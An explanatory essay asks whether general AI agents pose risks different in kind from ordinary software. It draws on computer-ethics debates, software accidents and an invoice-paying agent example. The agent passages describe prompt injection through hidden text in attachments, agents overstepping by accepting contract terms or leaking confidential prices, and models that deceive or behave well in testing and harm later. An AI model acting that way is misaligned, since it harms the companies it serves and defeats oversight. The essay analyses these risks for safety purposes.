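# Are the risks of general AI systems different in kind from those of ordinary computers?

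## Ordinary programs and general AI systems

A general AI system is a computer system that can do a wide range of tasks that nobody built it specifically to do. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The same system can translate a letter and repair a faulty web page. Most software is narrower. A payroll program, for example, only calculates pay. Narrow software has caused deaths, market crashes and false alarms of nuclear attack, and engineers have spent decades developing methods to prevent such failures. Researchers disagree about whether general AI systems bring stronger forms of the same risks or new kinds of risk that those methods would miss.

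The answer determines whether governments and companies can extend their existing safety rules or must write new ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue for extending existing rules in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the curbs on trading that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. If the risks are new in kind, such rules could miss the worst of them, and lawmakers would have to write others with little experience to draw on. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies, drastic measures adopted for fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

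### How programmers build an ordinary program

Work on an ordinary program starts, at least in principle, with a specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do that is precise enough to check the system against. "Pay no invoice above $10,000 without a manager's approval" specifies one piece of behaviour, while "Handle invoices sensibly" is too vague to check. A programmer turns the specification into code, a list of instructions that the computer carries out as written. Testers run the code on cases whose right answers they already know, including borderline ones such as an invoice for exactly $10,000.

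Engineers check two things at this stage, for which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses the standard terms verification and validation. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people they are for. A program can pass verification and fail validation. For example, code that correctly enforces a specified limit of $10,000 passes verification, but it fails validation if the company's real limit is $5,000.

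When a test fails, the programmer traces the bad result back to the instruction that produced it, changes that instruction and runs the tests again. In a large program the search can take weeks, and the change may break something else. But the mistake is usually in code that a person can find and read.

### How developers train a model and turn it into an agent

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Programmers write only the code for the arithmetic and the fitting procedure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the large models behind general systems as networks of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight that sets its strength. Data pass through the layers to produce an output. If the output is wrong, the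 training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then moves on to the next example.

Developers repeat this on a very large scale. They first collect and filter text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At this stage, a language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of a text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably give suitable answers, so developers train it further. They fit it to examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which each output is scored and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers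 alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

Developers shape the model's weights through examples and scores, and nobody writes the rule about $10,000 at any point in this process. When the model does something they don't want, developers change the training material and train it further, or change the instructions and filters around it, and then test again.

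Training does not by itself make a system general. The American health-records company Epic sold hospitals a model trained to predict sepsis. It was a narrow system, meaning a program or model that its makers built for one defined task. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that it did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. The fault came from the choice of data, because the model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis.

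An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, usually with software tools, to reach a goal that someone has given it. Song and colleagues' definition also specifies little or no human oversight. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers use an ordinary program, called scaffolding, to connect it to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a command line. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of the tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it, and the scaffolding carries out that step and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished or a time or spending limit is reached. A person can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat, but in an agent the scaffolding may act on it, for example by sending an instruction to a bank.

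### Generality is a matter of degree

No sharp line separates narrow systems from general ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task, so the same effort covers more tasks. Machine learning was one such step, because it let programmers collect examples for many tasks instead of devising the logic for each. Large language models are a higher step, and have made a translation application almost trivial to build. Systems in the middle of the ladder are hard to classify. Few people outside the field would call AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, general, but Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt models of its type to related work, such as designing peptides.

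The ladder measures methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that applications lag behind methods. Where errors have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate, the effort of building a dependable system has not fallen in the same way. A system may be able to attempt a job years before a company can safely rely on it.

Generality is also distinct from both autonomy and superhuman ability, although debates about AI often treat the three as one. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself, but it plays only board games. A self-driving car makes its own decisions in traffic, in some cities with nobody at the wheel, but it only drives. A chat assistant without tools can discuss nearly anything, but it takes no action in the world and is worse than a competent professional at much of what it discusses. An argument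 based on how long a machine runs unsupervised is therefore about autonomy, and it may apply to the car as much as to the assistant.

### What general systems could do by November 2026

Companies now sell AI agents that carry out tasks, as well as chat assistants. *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, takes spoken requests through a watch to book event tickets or track expenses, and that OpenAI lets a customer connect one always-on agent to several computers. *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (NDTV Profit, 2026) covers more expensive systems, reporting Anthropic's claim that its newest models can work alone for hours or days. According to Anthropic, a team of agents running an earlier version of Fable 5.2 rewrote a critical production service in a different programming language, and about 1,000 agents formalized a proof of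 Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours, with limited human help. Anthropic chose these demonstrations, so they don't show how often such agents fail.

According to OpenAI's internal estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

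Outside evidence is thinner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. AI models also seem to have weak judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises another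 outlet's story.

### Two ways to pay a supplier

Paying supplier invoices is a dull job that nearly every company has, and either sort of system can do it.

Suppose a company gives the job to a fixed program. The program reads each invoice in a set format, looks up the purchase order by its number, and compares the supplier, the items and the amount. If everything matches within a small tolerance and the total is no more than $10,000, it pays the supplier's account on file. Anything else goes into a queue for a clerk.

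Now suppose the company gives the job to a general agent instead. A manager types a short instruction to pay suppliers what they are owed, on time, and sort out any problems. The agent reads the mailbox, opens the attachments, finds the orders, logs in to the bank and makes the transfers. When an invoice and an order do not match, it writes to the supplier. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) points out that real invoices come with variant spellings of the supplier's name, payments split across months and dates that do not line up. A fixed program passes most of these to a clerk, and an agent is appealing because it could handle them itself. Designers of business software already have agents in mind for such cases. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one agent for matching invoices to orders, another for exceptions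 and a third for disputes with suppliers.

The fixed program can go wrong in several ways. Its code may have a bug, such as reading a decimal comma as a thousands separator, so that €12,50 becomes €1,250. If its specification leaves out a check for repeated invoice numbers, it will pay the same bill twice. It will also pay a forged invoice that copies the details of a real order. It will repeat any error on every similar invoice until someone notices.

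The agent can misread the page. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned US Treasury records, the two leading agents reported the right figure in 64.8% and 60.0% of attempts. The wrong figures were often one digit off, and agents tended to report the printed number even when their own check contradicted it. Old government scans are probably harder to read than most invoices, but one wrong digit can misdirect a payment. Some errors also look like good data. In the trial that *If You Want Coherence* describes, three extraction errors would have produced well-formed tables with important values missing, and later steps would have used them without any warning. A missing invoice number can lead to a double payment. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that hold a digital wallet, covers double payment, overspending and dishonest sellers, and settled transfers in the payment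 system it uses are final.

Handling exceptions brings its own errors, partly because companies seldom write down how they do it. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models build an agent that screens invoices, but they aren't given the rule for what counts as suspect and have to get it from the customer. The costly error there is failing to flag a bad invoice. *TRACE* (2026) describes such a case, in which an agent passes a $45,000 invoice because it matches the order and falls under the $50,000 threshold in the company's written procedure. That procedure is out of date, and current policy requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The supplier's record is flagged for that review, and the order lists procurement approval as pending. A clerk might have noticed the pending approval and stopped, whereas a fixed program with the old threshold in its code would have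 paid the invoice.

The agent can also do things for which the fixed program has no instructions. It might accept new payment terms by email, send a supplier a confidential price list to settle an argument, or follow text that a fraudster has hidden in an attachment (known as prompt injection). The company also lacks an operating envelope for the agent, which is a defined range of conditions and uses for which someone has shown it to be safe.

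Engineers in system safety, which covers the dangers in a whole system, including its people and organisations, would describe all this in terms of hazards. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, if a supplier's bank details are changed and nobody rings the supplier to confirm them, the unconfirmed details are a hazard. They can sit in the records for months before the next invoice arrives, and the harm occurs if money then goes to a thief's account. Both systems can get into that state. The fixed program does so when a clerk reads a forged email and types in the new account number, while the agent can do so without a clerk.

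## What would make a risk different in kind

A forged email giving new bank details for a supplier is an old trick that can fool either a clerk or an AI agent. Whether the agent's mistake is a new kind of risk depends on what must be new, which could be how the harm comes about, how it is prevented, or only how often it happens. Philosophers had a similar argument about ordinary computers from the late 1970s into the 2000s, and part of the difficulty was that they meant different things by "new".

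### The uniqueness debate in computer ethics

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, the argument began between two colleagues at Old Dominion University. Walter Maner noticed in 1976, while teaching medical ethics there, that computers made many of the problems in his course more complicated and sometimes seemed to create problems that would not otherwise exist. Deborah Johnson agreed that computers gave old problems "a new twist", but she did not believe they had produced any wholly new ones. Other philosophers joined the argument, which they came to call the uniqueness debate.

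In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, a revision of a 1996 paper, Maner counts a problem as unique to computing if computers are essential to it, it depends on some property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them, or at least not in anything like its present form. His evidence in each case is the lack of a satisfactory analogy. A satisfactory analogy has to involve a machine other than a computer, and people have to be able to carry their moral judgements over from it to the computing problem.

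One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the count in a 16-bit word, which could hold no whole number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768, the whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. A car's odometer also returns to zero when it runs out of digits, but the engine and brakes keep working. Maner could find no machine without a computer in which one overflowing counter stops everything else, so he considered the failure unique to computers.

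The hospital's equipment in the example failed in a new way, but it is less clear that the failure raised a new moral problem, since people had long asked who should answer for faulty hospital equipment. Maner's definition also rules out some obvious comparisons. He describes a programmer who takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts, collecting $6,000 a year. A dishonest bookkeeper could do something similar on a smaller scale, but a bookkeeper is not a machine, so the comparison doesn't count.

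In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, an extract from the 2001 edition of her 1985 textbook, Johnson describes such problems as new species of traditional moral issues. Each belongs to a familiar genus, such as privacy or property, but has features that earlier cases lacked. Before computers, nobody had wanted to own a sequence of steps written as ones and zeros, which anyone could copy without taking the original away. Lawmakers had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which copyright covers, or more like a process, which a patent covers. Johnson stresses that neither answer was right in advance. But the question was still about property, and lawmakers used property law to help them decide it.

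The philosopher James Moor looked instead at whether existing rules cover what computers make possible. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) he argued that computers give people new choices for which they have no policies, or only inadequate ones, and he called these gaps "policy vacuums". Stealing an office computer in a burglary creates no such gap, because the law on burglary already covers it. Gaps can also close. Johnson recalls that early mainframes had no formal rules about who could read their files, and that legislators and companies later supplied some. The lack of a law on AI agents is therefore poor evidence that their risks are new in kind, since any technology that spreads faster than legislators work will lack laws at first.

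Moor thought that computers produced so many of these gaps because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical steps. So the computers of 1985 were already general in a sense, but somebody had to write a program for each new use, whereas the user of a general AI system can often just ask it to do a new task.

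Herman Tavani, who reviewed the debate in 2002, also found a gap in the reasoning on Maner's side. According to the summary of his textbook in *Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017), computers may have unique features and may raise ethical issues, but it does not follow that any of those issues are unique. Online bullying, for example, is still bullying, even though anonymity makes the bully much harder to find.

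Much of the disagreement goes away once these claims are separated. Maner had good reason to think that computers can fail and be misused in ways that other machines can't, and Johnson had good reason to think that people could judge the results with moral ideas they already had. In later editions, she accepted that computers had raised new specific questions, and denied only that these required additions to moral theory. *Foundational issues in information ethics* describes an even stronger version of uniqueness, in which acts involving computers would have moral qualities that no other acts have. Engineers and legislators don't need a claim that strong, because a failure can require new methods even if everybody already agrees that it is bad.

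### Legal change and the burden of proof

Ryan Calo, a law professor, proposed a more practical test in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He calls a technology exceptional if bringing it into general use requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions to preserve or replace an existing balance of values. A technology can be important, and even force a court to change a rule, without meeting that standard.

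Under an old common-law doctrine, a landowner owned the air above the land without limit, which would have made every aeroplane flight a series of trespasses. The US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in 1946, in a chicken farmer's case about low-flying military aircraft. That decision changed one rule. Pilot licensing, aircraft certification and air traffic control together come closer to the kind of change Calo had in mind. He argued that robots would raise distinct legal issues because they can do physical harm, carry out tasks in ways that nobody can anticipate, and blur the line between a person and an instrument.

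Calo's test is hard to apply because of the word "requires". Legislators sometimes rewrite laws in a panic or leave bad ones in place, so their behaviour does not prove whether a technology made a legal change necessary.

One way to handle this uncertainty is to put the burden of proof on those who claim that AI risks are different in kind. The US Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. According to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci urged NIST to adopt a "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other technology.

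A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. Courts in many places presume that a person is dead after seven years without news, unless evidence shows that the person is alive. Under the proposal to NIST, existing rules extend to an AI risk by default, and anyone who wants separate rules has to show that the existing ones fall short.

Grotto had helped guide the development of NIST's cybersecurity framework under President Obama. He pointed out that many of the harms were familiar, since credit scoring could discriminate by race or sex long before lenders used AI. He also expected AI to run alongside and inside older systems, so under separate frameworks the operator of a single power plant would have to reconcile two sets of rules.

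The Stanford article also describes a weakness that is a good candidate for rebutting the presumption. In ordinary cybersecurity, specialists list each vulnerability in a catalogue and rate its severity, and the vendor issues a patch. A trained model's weakness can instead lie in how it learned its task. Attackers who work out how a face-screening model operates can fool it with slightly distorted images, and there may be no faulty line of code to patch. Under the presumption, this would justify a new procedure for that weakness but not a change to the rest of the framework. NIST took a similar course in its 2023 framework, which builds on existing practice but lists ways AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

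The effect of a presumption in favor of existing rules depends on how much evidence it takes to rebut it. If only a disaster can rebut it, it will protect those rules in exactly the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If a plausible story is enough, it will make little difference. Experiments are a reasonable middle course. Engineers could take a safeguard that works on ordinary software, make an honest attempt to adapt it, and show that it still fails on an AI system doing the same job. The proposal also dates from the year before ChatGPT, and the examples in the Stanford article are mostly narrow systems for jobs such as hiring and facial recognition. A presumption that suits those systems may not suit an agent with access to a company's bank account.

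### Marginal risk measures size

Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns general-purpose models that anyone can download. The analyst specifies a threat, works out how serious it already was and how well existing defences dealt with it, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds and how hard that addition would be to defend against. In its simplest form the calculation is a subtraction:

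marginal risk = expected harm with the technology − expected harm without it

Suppose that fraudsters write forged invoices themselves and send 100 a month to a group of companies, which pay 2 of them. With a language model, the fraudsters send 2,000 better-written ones, and the companies pay 60. The marginal risk is 58 paid forgeries a month. Each forgery still succeeds because somebody believes a document, and a phone call to the supplier still exposes it. The companies already know what to check, though they may have to hire more clerks to do it.

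If Maner is right, the Washington hospital's failure had no counterpart outside computing, but the harm was modest, a period of manual work. Subtracting the baseline risk shows how much risk has increased, but not what has increased. The baseline is also a problem because it shifts. Once fraudsters all have language models, each new model adds little to what the previous one offered, but these small marginal risks can add up to a large total.

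A risk does not deserve more attention just because it is new. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that the boundaries of a research field influence who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach politicians. They object to reserving "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems, and they want researchers to judge all work on reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, on its merits. Separating new kinds of risk from old ones would do similar damage if people assumed the old ones were minor.

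### When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

If the fraudsters sent two million invoices instead of 2,000, the clerks could not ring every supplier, so the safeguard would fail even though each forgery worked the same way as before.

Some of the properties that Maner calls unique to computers, such as speed, are matters of degree. In the 1980s, traders used computers to profit from brief gaps between the price of stock futures and the price of the shares themselves. Anyone could have done the sums on paper, but the gap would have closed before they finished. Johnson distinguishes between possibilities that computers created, such as releasing a virus from a keyboard, and those they only made easier. For example, a shop could always have recorded every sale, but at great expense. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick give a harder case. People have always asked around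 about someone they have just met, but a computer search can turn up so much more that it may call for a different moral judgement.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic account of such changes in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the behaviour of large, complex systems from those laws, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Heavier molecules of the same shape do so more slowly, and a molecule as large as a sugar in practice keeps its left-handed or right-handed form. The same laws govern all these molecules, with no sharp line between them, but a chemist has to describe the sugar differently.

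Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to AI in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of blog posts. He compared AI to uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. He noted that language models, once they were large enough, had begun to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, although their developers had not directly trained them to do this. He expected more such changes and warned that forecasters who only extended current trends would miss them.

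Other researchers disagreed about whether the jumps were real. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

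An eight-digit bank account number illustrates the point made by Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose that a model copies each digit correctly with probability p, and that errors in different digits are independent. It then copies the whole number correctly with probability p⁸, which is 0.4% when p is 50%, 17% when p is 80%, and 92% when p is 99%. As p rises, a researcher who counts only perfect copies will see an ability appear rather suddenly, while one who counts correct digits will see steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family of models. They also made jumps appear in image models by choosing a strict score.

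Their reply accounts for many of the reported jumps, but probably not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their prediction error in pre-training instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the error fell below a certain level, and then performance rose, even when the researchers used a smooth score. A jump on a graph is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but some abilities may not grow smoothly.

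For safety, a score that gives no partial credit is often the right one, because a payment with seven of the eight account digits correct goes to the wrong account. As the agent gets better at copying digits, the company at some point trusts it with the bank login. The company's risks change at that point, even if the model improved gradually.

### Tests of precedent, method and recovery

Three narrower tests, of precedent, method and recovery, are more useful than a general ruling on whether the risks differ in degree or in kind. A risk that passes one of these tests looks like an ordinary computing risk in that respect.

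A risk passes the precedent test if earlier computers caused harm by the same mechanism. Some complaints about AI look less new under this test. For example, nobody can try a general system on every possible input, but Maner made the same complaint about a form with spaces for a name, an address and a phone number. Testing that form exhaustively would take about 10⁶⁶ cases, so engineers try borderline values and a sample of the rest.

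Whether a risk seems different in kind depends partly on what AI is compared with. The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* compares it with buggy software, with complex systems such as finance, with an agent whose interests differ from those of the person it acts for, and with a more advanced culture or species. A risk that is new to computers may be familiar from human organizations. For example, there is little precedent in payroll software for an agent that follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, though employees trying to earn a bonus have often done this.

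A risk passes the method test if a known safeguard, such as an approval limit or a trading halt, still works once engineers have adapted it. It passes the recovery test if people can still notice the failure and correct it before the harm becomes permanent.

Prompt injection, such as when a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, arguably passes the precedent test but fails the method test. Since the 1990s attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and badly written websites have carried them out. In both cases a computer treats a stranger's material as an instruction. Programmers learned to stop the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives the manager's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to make it treat part of that text only as data. A critic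 could reply that prompt injection fails the precedent test too, because reading a sentence and executing a database command are different mechanisms.

The risk from the agent that accepts new payment terms by email fails the precedent test, because no fixed payment program could negotiate. But companies have long limited which employees can commit them to a contract, and they can require a manager's approval before an agent sends such an email. With that limit in place, the risk passes the method test.

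Double payment fails the recovery test if transfers are final, because the company cannot reverse the duplicate payment and depends on the supplier to return the money. This risk is as old as payment software, and checking invoice numbers prevents most cases. The fixed program would fail the test in the same circumstances, so a fair comparison has to put both systems in the same setting.

A risk that fails only the precedent test is seldom alarming. If known safeguards fail but people can still notice and repair the damage, engineers can develop better safeguards by trial and error, as they did for earlier machines. They cannot learn this way when recovery fails too, so it would be a mistake to wait for an accident as evidence against Grotto's presumption.

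## The view that the risks continue those of ordinary computing

The view that AI risks extend older ones draws on a long record of computer accidents. By 2019, ordinary programs had done harm in several ways that people now describe as unique to AI, and most of those programs were far simpler than a language model. Proponents add that engineers learned from these accidents how to prevent others, and that the lessons still apply.

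### Five accidents with ordinary software

Critics often call AI opaque, and the software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, was also opaque to its operators. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least three of them died. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and changed it to electrons within seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software did not register it. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that suggested the patient had received much less than the prescribed 180 rads. She pressed the key to continue. Later estimates of the dose ranged from 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

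An earlier model had separate safety circuits that kept the same mistake from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that overconfidence in the design led people to discount the early incidents.

Ordinary computing already carried a risk of nuclear war in 1979. On 9 November that year, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found they had detected nothing. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put false numbers of incoming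 missiles into the warning messages, and bomber crews started their engines.

Software that copies itself out of its author's control dates from the same period. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread across the early internet. He meant it to be unobtrusive, so it checked whether each machine already had a copy. In case administrators faked the answer, he made it install itself anyway one time in seven, which was often enough that copies piled up until the machines stalled. The worm reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then online, and a message explaining how to stop it arrived late because the network was clogged.

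Knight Capital, a large American share trader, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new trading software onto one of eight servers. On that server, customers' orders triggered a function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function could no longer count the orders it had filled, so it kept sending more to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the losses worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers.

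Boeing's MCAS, software on the 737 MAX, overrode the plane's pilots. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. As Kroll and colleagues recount, the company had argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although it worked differently on the airliner.

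These accidents are good evidence that neither opacity nor speed alone makes the risks of AI unprecedented, but they are weaker evidence about a system that combines such features with broad ability. The Morris worm could copy itself, but it could not have written to an administrator to talk him out of unplugging the machine. In each case, investigators also found a cause that an engineer could identify and change, such as the old function on Knight's eighth server. These accidents don't show whether the same is possible with a trained model.

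### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The fullest statement of the continuity view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, because both changed society over decades while people and institutions adapted. They leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment, so the essay is of little use in assessing a modern equivalent of the NORAD alarms.

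Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their remote ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI system with people who are also using AI, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than those people at most things that matter. Chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it. When a real task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the rest.

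They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it also has power, so they focus mostly on limiting what AI systems can control. They contrast this with the approach of people who worry about superintelligence, who doubt that anyone can keep power away from a very capable system and concentrate on making its goals safe.

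Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Adoption can look faster than it is. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took almost 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

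Slow adoption matters for safety because it lets people try systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put such a system in charge of something important. They also think that careless companies tend to do worse than careful ones. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and was the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. A handful of companies is weak evidence for a general rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies were an exception. Their harms were hard to trace to a product, and neither customers nor regulators punished them much.

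Organisations can use the time to install safeguards, many of which engineers already have. The invoice-paying agent shows how they would carry over:

| Safeguard | What it means | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each user or program gets only the access its task needs | The agent can pay suppliers on file but cannot change their bank details |
| Fail-safe | A malfunction leaves the system in a safe state | If the agent stops halfway, no money moves and a clerk gets the invoice |
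| Circuit breaker | Operations stop when a measure crosses a set limit | Payments halt once the day's total reaches twice the usual amount |
| Auditing | Someone checks periodically whether the system meets its goals | An accountant compares a sample of payments with the orders |

None of these safeguards requires anyone to know why the model acted as it did. The bank refuses the change of account details whether the agent misread an email or followed a fraudster's instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on having a person approve every action, because the approver tends either to approve actions without checking them or to slow the system so much that a less careful competitor wins.

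Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of relying on the model to refuse harmful requests. When a user asks for a persuasive email, the model usually has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that depends on what the user does next. They would put the main defences where the email arrives, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. They expect these defences, developed against human attackers, to also help against a misaligned AI system, one that pursues something its developer or user did not intend.

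This leaves catastrophic misalignment, which they call "speculative", meaning that people do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the uncertainty came from the measurements, and better ones resolved it. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made now could settle whether one will break out in the next decade.

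Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the argument for it depends on assumptions that research might show to be false. The best-known version is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have to be clever enough to seize power, yet take a simple request so literally that it misunderstood it, and it would have to pass every earlier test. In a more sophisticated version, the system behaves well during testing and does harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help catch it.

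### Accidents in whole systems

System safety engineers reach a similar position for different reasons. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field who co-wrote the standard investigation of the Therac-25, argues that accidents often happen when every part works as its designers intended. These parts include managers, regulators and the laws that determine whether anyone reports a near miss.

Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this to the first *International AI Safety Report*. The report concluded that tests of general systems often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe found this unsurprising because technical tests are not meant to capture the setting in which people will use a system. He mainly objects that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability. For example, an agent that reads 99.9% of invoices correctly is reliable,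 but it is unsafe if its rare mistakes send large sums to strangers. An unreliable agent may be quite safe if it can only draft payments for a clerk.

Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes that led to earlier disasters. One is treating a convenient measure as if it were the thing that matters. American developers built a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used past spending on each patient to measure how ill they were. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Kroll and colleagues see the same mistake when an AI company treats a good score on a safety benchmark as proof that a product is safe.

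Another old mistake is to suppress bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when depositors withdrew their money. As a parallel in the technology industry, Kroll and colleagues cite Frances Haugen's testimony that Meta ignored its own researchers' findings on how Instagram affected teenage girls.

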